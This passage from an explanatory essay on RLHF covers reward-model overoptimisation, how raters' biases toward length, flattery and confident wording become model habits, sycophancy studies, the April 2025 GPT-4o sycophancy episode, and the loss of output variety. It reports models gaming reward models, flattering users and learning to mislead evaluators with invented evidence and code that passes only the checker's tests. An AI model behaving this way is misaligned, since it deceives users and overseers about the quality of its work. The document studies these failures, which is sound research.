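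To study overoptimisation, Stiennon and colleagues also trained several generators against an early reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties, and had people compare the results with the reference summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, people liked them less, though the reward model still scored them highly, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Many of the most heavily optimised summaries ended with the same rude phrase.

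Measuring this decline in detail takes a great many human judgements, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a simulation instead. InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model served as the "gold" judge, and its score was defined as true quality. The gold judge labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. Gao and colleagues trained new reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels, then optimised the generator against them. Because the gold judge could score any number of outputs, the researchers could track true quality throughout the optimisation.

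They measured how far the generator had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n sampling, true quality R followed a simple curve:

R = d(a − bd)

Here R is zero for the starting model, a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how strongly overoptimization pulls it down. Suppose that a = 1 and b = 0.1, and, for simplicity, that the reward model's own score rises by 1 for each unit of d:

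| d | KL divergence | Reward model's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 64 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 0 |

The slope of the curve is a − 2bd, or 1 − 0.2d here, so true quality peaks at d = 5. By d = 10 it has fallen back to its starting value, even though the reward model's score is at its highest yet. A developer who watched only that score would see steady progress.

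These values of a and b are only illustrative. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, and Gao and colleagues used this formula to calculate d. Reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. The largest n they tried was 60,000, which gives d ≈ 3.2. They had chosen the form of the curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results of the larger test well.

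Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, R = d(a − b log d), in which the logarithm makes the decline more gradual. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, quality peaks at about d = 4.5 and returns to zero at about d = 12.2. Gao and colleagues caution that this formula probably fails very close to the starting model. They also found that reinforcement learning moves the generator much further for the same improvement, so d can't be compared between the two methods.

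Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall in true quality. Suppose the model's score is true quality plus unrelated noise, both following a bell curve with equal variance. Each extra point of score then reflects, on average, half a point of true quality, so selecting higher-scoring answers would still raise true quality, but only half as fast as the score. For true quality to fall, the reward model must also be wrong in some other way, for instance by giving high scores to unusual texts that its training examples did not cover.

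Gao and colleagues then varied one part of the system at a time:

- Larger reward models allowed a higher peak, and the change was smooth enough to predict.
- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guess. Above that, more comparisons helped, whereas four passes over the same comparisons did no better than one.
- A larger generator gained less from the training, because it started from a higher level, but its quality peaked at about the same distance.
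- A KL penalty made training settle earlier but gave no better quality at any given distance, so its effect was like stopping sooner. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Gwern's 7,400 ratings were well above the 2,000 mark, but that mark comes from a simulation in which the gold judge always chose the output with the higher score. A person choosing between two tunes is less consistent. The gold judge's consistency also makes the simulation easier than real training, and Gao later said that the synthetic set-up probably underestimates overoptimization.

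Overoptimization also occurs in methods that do not use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines such methods, including direct preference optimization, and measures quality using GPT-4's choices between the model's answers and human ones. The curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

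### Repeated rounds of comparisons

In an online discussion of GANs and overoptimization, Gao noted that the simulation's reward model was trained only on the starting model's outputs and then frozen, unlike a GAN's discriminator. Gao expected repeated rounds of labelling, which are closer to how a GAN trains, to reduce overoptimization by making b smaller. In the example above, halving b to 0.05 would move the peak from d = 5 to d = 10 and double the best quality from 2.5 to 5. Gao also thought mode collapse in GANs was largely a separate problem.

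In each round, the reward model stays frozen while the generator trains. Raters then compare the new outputs, and the reward model retrains on all the comparisons collected so far.

Ziegler and colleagues tested a faster version, in which raters kept comparing new outputs while the generator trained, and the reward model was retrained 19 times. With 60,000 labels, this generator won 64% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 65% on news against one whose reward model had learned from the same number of labels, all on the original GPT-2's outputs. On the style tasks, with 5,000 labels, labeling new outputs during training made no real difference. It therefore seems to matter more for harder tasks, although training runs varied considerably and the researchers could not afford to repeat them.

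In the faster version, raters had to return their choices within about half an hour, which left little time to catch careless work. The researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after training had finished, and they blamed poor labels for much of the trouble with summaries. The reward model had up-to-date examples, but some favored copying. OpenAI decided to collect labels in large batches from then on, with time to check each batch.

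Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in rounds, training their first reward model on about 10,800 and later ones on about 42,000, 47,000 and finally 65,000. By the end, slightly under a quarter of the comparisons included at least one summary from a generator already trained with reinforcement learning. They chose the batches unsystematically, and models and settings improved along the way, so it is unclear from their results how much the fresh comparisons contributed. InstructGPT relied even less on repeated rounds. Most of its comparisons used outputs from models trained only on demonstrations.

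Gwern's experiment suggests that more rounds of labelling may not be enough. Gwern deliberately let the generator drift far from the original model so that it would produce bad tunes that the reward model scored highly, and then labelled those tunes. The generator then produced only slightly different tunes, which the reward model again scored too highly. With a small reward model and one rater, each round of labelling seems to have corrected the reward model on little more than the labelled tunes.

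More recent work puts a number on what additional comparisons can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that for a generator trained on one fixed set of comparisons, the gain in true quality can't exceed:

σ √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence the generator may use, σ is the standard deviation of true quality among possible answers, and p is the fraction of compared answers that are relevant to a new prompt.

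The formula contains two limits. A generator that stays close to its starting point can't improve much, however good its judge is. Even if it moves further, it can't do better, on average, than the best answer the comparisons could identify, and M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The best of many random draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If every answer is relevant (p = 1), the second limit is 3.9 standard deviations above average for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 for a million.

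Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted square-root-and-logarithm pattern with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. They used it to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. The pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results, and it held when they added noise to the labels. Under this pattern, increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000 would raise the attainable gain by only about 12%. It also suggests that developers should let the generator drift further as they collect more comparisons, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the total.

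The proof assumes that whoever chooses which pairs to compare knows nothing about the quality of the answers. Repeated rounds break this assumption because the new answers come from a generator that has already learned from earlier comparisons. Raters then judge better answers than the starting model would usually produce, along with the particular mistakes the last reward model made. The 12% figure is therefore an estimate for enlarging a single batch, and comparisons from a later round could be worth more.

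## How raters' errors become the model's habits

Overoptimization begins when the reward model's scores stop matching what raters think. But a generator can also go wrong when the reward model predicts its raters perfectly, because raters make mistakes. If premise 4 is right and the human signal determines the finished model's quality, those mistakes should appear in its answers. Reinforcement learning can also make them far more common than they were among the raters.

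### From a slight preference to a habit

Suppose a generator flatters the user in half of its answers and is candid in the other half, with no other difference in quality. Raters who see one of each choose the flattering answer 55% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these choices scores the flattering answer higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.20.

At the RLHF target, the odds of flattery are therefore exp(0.20/β) times what they were before, and a smaller β means a weaker KL penalty:

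| β | Odds of flattery multiplied by | If 50% of answers flattered before | If 1% of answers flattered before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% | 36% |

If a generator starts out flattering half the time, training with a penalty weight of β = 1 makes it flatter exactly as often as the raters chose flattery. With a weaker penalty, it flatters much more often. Penalties this weak are used in practice; *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses β = 0.04.

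The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences exactly and that training continues until the generator reaches the target. In practice, training usually stops earlier, so the shift is smaller. The shift is also smaller if the generator rarely flattered to begin with, as the last column shows.

Suppose the candid answer is also more accurate, and accuracy alone would lead raters to choose it 60% of the time. Accuracy then adds 0.41 to its reward, more than the 0.20 that flattery adds to the other answer. At β = 0.05, training turns an even split between the two answers into 98% candid answers. RLHF amplifies whichever preference is stronger overall, so it can remove a fault as well as entrench it.

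Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that mild optimisation increases it if answers that agree with the user have a higher average reward than answers that correct the user. Raters can prefer agreement in most pairs and still produce rewards that favour correction on average. For example, if they choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, the fitted rewards favour correction by an average of 0.11, because the strong preference in the tenth pair outweighs the weak preferences in the other nine.

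Under stronger optimisation, the highest-scoring answers matter more than the average. Suppose every correcting answer has a reward of 0, while 99% of agreeing answers have a reward of −0.1 and the other 1% have a reward of 0.5. Agreeing answers have the lower average reward. At β = 1, an even split between agreeing and correcting answers becomes 48% agreement, a slight improvement. At β = 0.05, where optimisation is stronger, it becomes more than 99% agreement, because the generator has learned to write the rare, persuasive kind. A developer who tested the reward model only on typical answers would not predict this increase.

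### Length

Stiennon and colleagues noticed in 2020 that their reward model was biased towards long summaries. Singhal and colleagues later measured how much of RLHF's apparent success such a bias could explain. They started from fine-tuned Llama models with 7 billion parameters and used three sets of preferences. For WebGPT, human raters compared long answers to questions. The Stack Exchange preferences came from upvotes on that group of question-and-answer sites. For RLCD, a language model wrote deliberately better and worse replies.

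| Preferences | Longer answer preferred | Average length before RLHF | Average length after RLHF | Reward gain not explained by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | 27% |

For the last column, the researchers grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band. The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers after training were as short as those before it. When a stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, the figure was 15%.

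Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that took no account of what an answer said:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

On WebGPT, the formula's target length was 156 tokens. Language models standing in for human annotators preferred answers from the generator trained with the formula to the fine-tuned model's answers 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. On the other two datasets, training with the formula did one percentage point better than training with the learned reward model.

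These annotators may favour long answers, but that does not fully explain the result. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the fine-tuned model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, although it produced longer answers than the generator trained on the formula. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the generator from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to lengthen them with detail. Longer answers can contain more information, so a preference for length is not purely a mistake.

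The raters' preference for longer answers was also mild, at 55.7%, close to the invented 55% for flattery. The reward model trained on their choices favored length much more strongly. Among answers to the same question, its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. For most training pairs, it could barely separate the two answers. When its scores clearly favored one answer, it was usually the longer one, and nearly all of its confident errors favored the longer answer. The reward model seems to have learned the easiest pattern in the data and little else, so it exaggerated the raters' bias before reinforcement learning began.

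### Confident wording

Raters can see at a glance that an answer is long, but checking whether it is true takes work. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested whether raters do that work in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). One group of crowd workers rated the overall quality of 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and another group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality ratings most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source lowered them much less.

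The researchers then had language models write 1,500 more texts, with hidden instructions to sound assertive or cautious, or to use complex or simple language. They checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves and compared their results with the crowd workers'. The workers missed factual errors overall, more of them in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. They thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than texts written without instructions about tone, whereas the researchers found fewer. Cautious texts tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong.

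Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show which causes which, since good answers may seem assertive because they are good. But a reward model trained on such ratings would learn the association either way.

The evidence that preference training makes models more assertive is weaker. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. The two models differ in many other ways, and Cohere had also used preference scores to fine-tune Command, so the researchers call this result preliminary.

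Invented references are a clear case of an error that only checking can reveal. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that someone has to look up the sources to tell a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced, and preference collection leaves out this laborious step.

### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). All five praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When the user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure, accuracy fell by as much as 27%. When the user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes changed their answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

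To test whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset that developers use to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, though not always first. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. These effects are small, but the calculation for flattery started from a preference of only 5 points.

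The next test used 266 common misconceptions to examine the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. This reward model had learned from both human and AI judgements. In 95% of cases, it gave a higher score to a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception than to a correction without an explanation. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The endorsements were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts.

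Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. In a separate test, best-of-n sampling with the same reward model made answers less likely to repeat users' mistakes or give way to their suggestions. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning started, so the raters' comparisons can't be the only source of its sycophancy.

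Shapira and colleagues' theory accounts for such mixed results because it predicts that optimisation will increase sycophancy on some prompts and reduce it on others. They tested this on prompts in which the user states a false belief or challenges a correct answer. For each, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that did not, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As n increased, best-of-n sampling produced more sycophancy on those prompts and less on the others. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the fine-tuned model it came from.

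This is good evidence that a reward model's bias carries over into a generator's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the bias came from raters, because Shapira and colleagues measured it in finished reward models and did not trace it to the raters' comparisons. A reward model may also score a false answer above a true one because it hasn't learned the relevant facts.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 saved models from five families to find the stage at which sycophancy appears. The models ranged from base models through supervised fine-tuning and preference training to the released versions. The researchers distinguish two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. One, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from base models and present in every model that had gone through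 later training. This rules out pretraining as the main source of the habit, but it does not show that raters caused it, because later training includes demonstrations as well as comparisons.

When the user's objection named an alternative answer, most of the later models abandoned high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones. High initial confidence therefore offers little protection against such objections, even though RLHF has little to amplify in a generator that almost never agrees with a false belief.

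There is also some doubt about what these tests measure. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identified five ways researchers measure sycophancy and found that none of them examines how people perceive the answers. Changing an answer after an objection can be reasonable if the user is likely to know better. Sycophancy is clearest when the first answer was correct and the user gave no reason to doubt it.

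### Answers that persuade without being correct

A rater with the facts at hand may still fail to use them in the time available. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured what generators learn under those conditions. One generator chose between two answers to a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs. Both had 7 billion parameters and had already learned from demonstrations.

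For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter prompts and compare two models' answers. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed its two simplest tests. A trial had shown that people checking programs mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

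After training, 35 people with experience in teaching, writing or similar work judged the answers, with three minutes for each. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them. None of the judges knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

| Task and judge used in training | Increase in outputs that people accepted | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
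|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were correct only slightly more often than before, so people were accepting more of them without good reason. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it, so they were not being lazier. Individually, 71% to 76% of evaluators got worse on the questions, and 90% got worse on the programs.

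The evaluators' comments help explain why. The original generator often argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, or cited evidence that made no sense. After RLHF, it kept to one side and invented more believable evidence, including statistics. Its programs had fewer of the obvious errors that people look for first and were harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests. One program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The original generator's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

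Wen and colleagues also trained generators on whether each output was correct. These generators were correct more often and misled people far less often when they were wrong. So the training algorithm worked, and the problem was what it optimised for. This is some of the best evidence that the discriminator matters, because the discriminator was the part that changed.

It is less clear how far the result extends. A simulated rater judged the programs, although its verdicts matched the students' about as well as the students' verdicts matched each other. Persuasion may also have been easier for small generators to learn than the tasks themselves, and a stronger generator might earn more of its approval by being correct.

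### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that was too agreeable. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version.

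In its first account of the mistake, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed the use of memory and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

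OpenAI did not publish the reward weights, but an invented example shows how a modest change in them could have had a large effect. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.1 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.2 higher. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total reward, the candid answer scores 0.04 higher overall. If it makes up 50%, the flattering answer scores 0.05 higher. At β = 0.05, a generator that began with an even split would flatter in 31% of its answers in the first case and 73% in the second.

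Unlike the raters whose comparisons trained InstructGPT, a user who gives a thumbs-up wrote the prompt, sees one answer rather than two, and has no instructions about what to reward. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also judge the answers, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to favour the answer that shares it. They have not tested this, but ChatGPT's buttons and Chatbot Arena both let users judge answers to their own prompts.

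*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who had worked on InstructGPT, calling the use of thumbs-up data risky. Lowe thought this was the first time OpenAI had used the data as an additional reward. OpenAI's first account mentions such feedback as a usual part of its training, so the separate reward signal may have been new rather than the data.

Several checks failed to stop the release. OpenAI's automatic behaviour tests gave good results, but none of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users who got the new model seemed to like it. The trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it was unlikely to expose a model that had learned to win approval. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the favourable trial. It later called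 this the wrong decision.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block releases over behavioural faults, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when user trials look good. It said it would give more weight to expert testers' impressions, offer some models to volunteers first, and change how it collects feedback to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

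The episode supports premise 4 in one respect, because a new source of human feedback apparently changed a finished model's character in a single update. But OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. If that explanation is right, the same pretrained model could be more or less sycophantic depending on how its developers weighted the signals, and OpenAI, not its users, chose the weighting.

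### Better raters and corrected rewards

Hosking and colleagues suggest that trained and well-motivated raters might avoid some of these errors. Training seems to have worked for judgements of overall quality in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment with summaries.

Factual errors are harder for raters to judge. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) reports how well crowd workers agreed when they looked for factual errors in summaries. The workers had passed a qualification test of three real tasks and earned $12 an hour. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored 0.56 for errors that brought in outside information but only 0.19 for errors that distorted the source. Workers who disagree this much can't all be right, and a reward model can learn little from their judgments.

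Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators for accuracy, but the evaluators still accepted more wrong outputs after RLHF. They earned $3 for each correct judgement of an answer and $1.50 for each wrong one, and up to $9 for a correct judgement of a program. These payments applied only to the final evaluation, so the experiment does not show what a generator would learn from raters paid this way.

Taking a majority vote among several raters reduces random mistakes, but it can make a shared bias worse, because it increases the chance that the answer most raters favor is chosen, whether or not that answer is better. If each of five raters independently has a 60% chance of choosing the better answer, the majority chooses it 68% of the time. If each has a 55% chance of choosing the flattering answer, the majority chooses it 59% of the time, and the gap in reward almost doubles, from 0.20 to 0.38.

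Giving raters more time appears to help most. In Wen and colleagues' question task, the correct answers also came from people, with three to five readers working on each question without a time limit. Good human judgements were therefore available, but Wen and colleagues note that they cost too much for large-scale training. Tools that help raters, such as written criticisms of an answer or automatically generated tests for a program, might reduce the cost. Wen and colleagues say that most studies of these tools have not tried them on errors that are likely to mislead raters.

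Developers can also leave the raters alone and correct the reward. Singhal and colleagues tried several corrections for length, comparing each with ordinary RLHF:

- Tripling the KL penalty on WebGPT cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 120, but the shorter answers won only 45% of comparisons.
- Rescaling the rewards on WebGPT gave answers of 128 tokens that won 49%, so it removed most of the extra length at almost no cost. On the other two datasets it lowered the win rate to 46% and 41%.
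- Subtracting a penalty for length stopped the generator from learning on two of the three datasets.
- Removing comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often worked very well on Stack Exchange, where answers became shorter than before RLHF and won 57%. On WebGPT it left a reward model that was right only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing.

No correction worked on all three datasets. The result on WebGPT is the most discouraging, because it suggests that this reward model had learned little from raters' comparisons apart from length. The success on Stack Exchange shows that a reward model can learn other things once length is no longer the easiest clue.

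In a study of sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues changed only the text that the Claude 2 reward model read, adding an opening exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Best-of-n sampling produced less sycophantic answers with this change than without it, but both versions of the reward model fell far short of an ideal judge that always favours the truth. On the hardest misconceptions, choosing the best of 4,096 answers with the unmodified reward model gave a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for the ideal judge.

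Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops RLHF from making the generator more sycophantic. In the flattery example, that penalty would be 0.20, which cancels the gap. They did not test their version, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. The method needs a second judge that can recognise agreement, which is difficult when an answer supports the user only through what it emphasises or leaves out. The generator could also learn to exploit the second judge's errors.

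## How preference training narrows what a model writes, and whose taste it follows

A reader can spot flattery or an invented reference in a single answer, but has to compare many answers to notice lost variety. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking a chat model five times for a joke about coffee. Each time, the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. None of the answers is bad, but together they suggest that the model has only one joke about coffee.

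If premise 4 is right, the human signal should explain this bias too. RLHF could cause it if the target distribution favours a few high-scoring texts, if raters prefer familiar writing, or if a single reward model averages over people who disagree. Demonstrations can also narrow a model, so the stage at which variety disappears matters.

### Narrowing that the objective asks for

Mode collapse in a GAN is a training failure, because the generator fully meets its objective only if it can produce everything people write, including the violin sentence that the generator in the earlier example never sampled. In RLHF, a generator could match its target exactly and still lose most of its variety.

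We can measure the loss of variety by the effective number of texts, which is the number of equally common texts that would be as varied as the generator's output. It equals exp(H), where H is the entropy, the average of −log q(x). People wrote the three example sentences 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, which gives an effective number of 2.8. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the RLHF target has an effective number of 2.7 at β = 1, where the main change is which sentence is most common. The effective number falls to 1.8 at β = 0.5 and to almost exactly 1 at β = 0.1, where the other two sentences have nearly disappeared.

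A retrained discriminator would counteract this, because it lowers a text's score when the generator overproduces it. A frozen reward model scores each answer alone, so it gives the thousandth copy of a joke the same score as the first. Only the KL penalty rises with repetition, and it stays small when the generator just leaves something out. If the generator dropped the violin sentence and kept the other two in proportion, its KL divergence from the reference model would be −log 0.8, or 0.22. At β = 0.05, that lowers the reward by about 0.01 points.

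### Which stage removes the variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared a 7-billion-parameter Llama model after supervised fine-tuning with the same model after RLHF with β = 0.05. They reused the Reddit posts and human comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries. Each model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, and the researchers measured how much the 16 differed in wording and meaning, and whether they contradicted each other.

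RLHF greatly reduced the variety of wording and meaning, but made no clear difference to contradictions. When the researchers compared summaries of different posts, using one summary per post, variety also fell, though much less. This suggests the model had drifted towards one style whatever the post was about.

Best-of-16 sampling with the same reward model did not reduce variety across posts on the first two measures. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model alone can't explain the drop. But this method can move the output by a KL divergence of at most 1.8, so part of the difference may come from weaker optimisation.

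They tested KL penalties with β from 0.01 to 1 and found that a stronger penalty gave less variety as well as worse summaries. According to the target formula, a stronger penalty should instead preserve variety by keeping the generator close to the more varied fine-tuned model. These generators had therefore probably not reached their targets, and some of the narrowing came from the training process.

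In the same study, RLHF models were better than fine-tuned models at following multi-step instructions unlike those in their training data, so the loss of variety came with a benefit. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety between the instruction-following models, but suspected that their measures did not suit long answers.

A later experiment puts much of the blame on demonstrations. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released copies from each training stage. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other language models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from a broader mixture. RL-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The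 table gives the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks:

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think model had lost most of its variety before it was trained on any preference pairs. The Instruct model regained some variety when it was trained on the broader mixture, then lost much of it during DPO. GPT models judged some of Instruct's preference pairs, so human raters can't be responsible for all of the loss during DPO.

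Other researchers disagree about which stage matters most. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After training, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, drew answers that all had the same meaning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can also be more varied than the human data they should match, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct either too little or too much variety. The Olmo results fit both findings if the breadth of the demonstrations determines how much variety is left for preference training to remove.

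A model can write similar stories in different words, so counting different words can hide a loss of variety. When Think wrote stories, its score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

### A taste for the familiar

Even if two answers are equally good, raters may choose the more conventional one. *Verbalized Sampling* calls this typicality bias and connects it with findings in psychology that people like what they have met before and tend to believe what is easy to read. Its model of the reward is:

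r(x) = true quality + α log q₀(x)

Here q₀(x) is the probability of the text under a base model, which stands in for how typical the text is, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the RLHF target gives:

t(x) = q₀(x)^γ × exp(true quality / β) / Z, where γ = 1 + α/β

If α is above zero, γ is above 1, and common texts gain at the expense of rare ones. Suppose that the three example sentences are equally good:

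| Sentence | Reference model | Target at γ = 2 | Target at γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rained all day. | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| The bus was late. | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Her violin needs new strings. | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

To measure α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings. The answers in each pair had the same correctness rating but could differ in their helpfulness rating. The researchers estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical had 42% to 47% higher odds of being rated more helpful.

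Matching answers on correctness does not rule out other explanations. A clear, well-organised answer may also be more probable under a base model, and raters are right to prefer it.

The estimate of α also uses the average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens, a difference of 1 in the average is a difference of 100 in the total, so α in the formula should be 0.0057. At β = 0.05, that gives γ = 1.1, a slight narrowing. For a ten-token joke, γ would be 2.1. By this calculation, typicality bias could narrow short answers considerably but can't by itself explain why long stories resemble each other.

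*Verbalized Sampling* also tested five base models, which had no preference training, on four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one 52% to 62% of the time. One of the datasets had labels from GPT-4, so the preference for typical text is not confined to human raters. Collecting more comparisons would not remove this preference, because a reward model that predicts its raters perfectly also predicts their preference for typical text.

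Overused words could have the same origin. Juzek and Ward (2025) examine the influence of human feedback on such words in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. RLHF can amplify a slight preference for a word, as it can for flattery. If a word appears in 1% of a generator's answers, and raters choose the answer that contains it 52% of the time when nothing else differs, the word appears in almost 5% of the target's answers at β = 0.05. A regular reader might notice that increase, even though no rater would notice so slight a preference.

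Yet at least one well-known habit of language models, reusing names such as Elara and Elias in fiction, came from example texts. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the data used after pretraining. A developer who saw only the finished model might easily have attributed the habit to raters' preferences.

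### Similar answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models often narrow in similar directions, which would be unexpected if each developer's raters had their own tastes. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and had 25 models answer 100 of them 50 times each. To measure how similar two answers were, they turned each into a vector and compared the vectors, with identical answers scoring 1.

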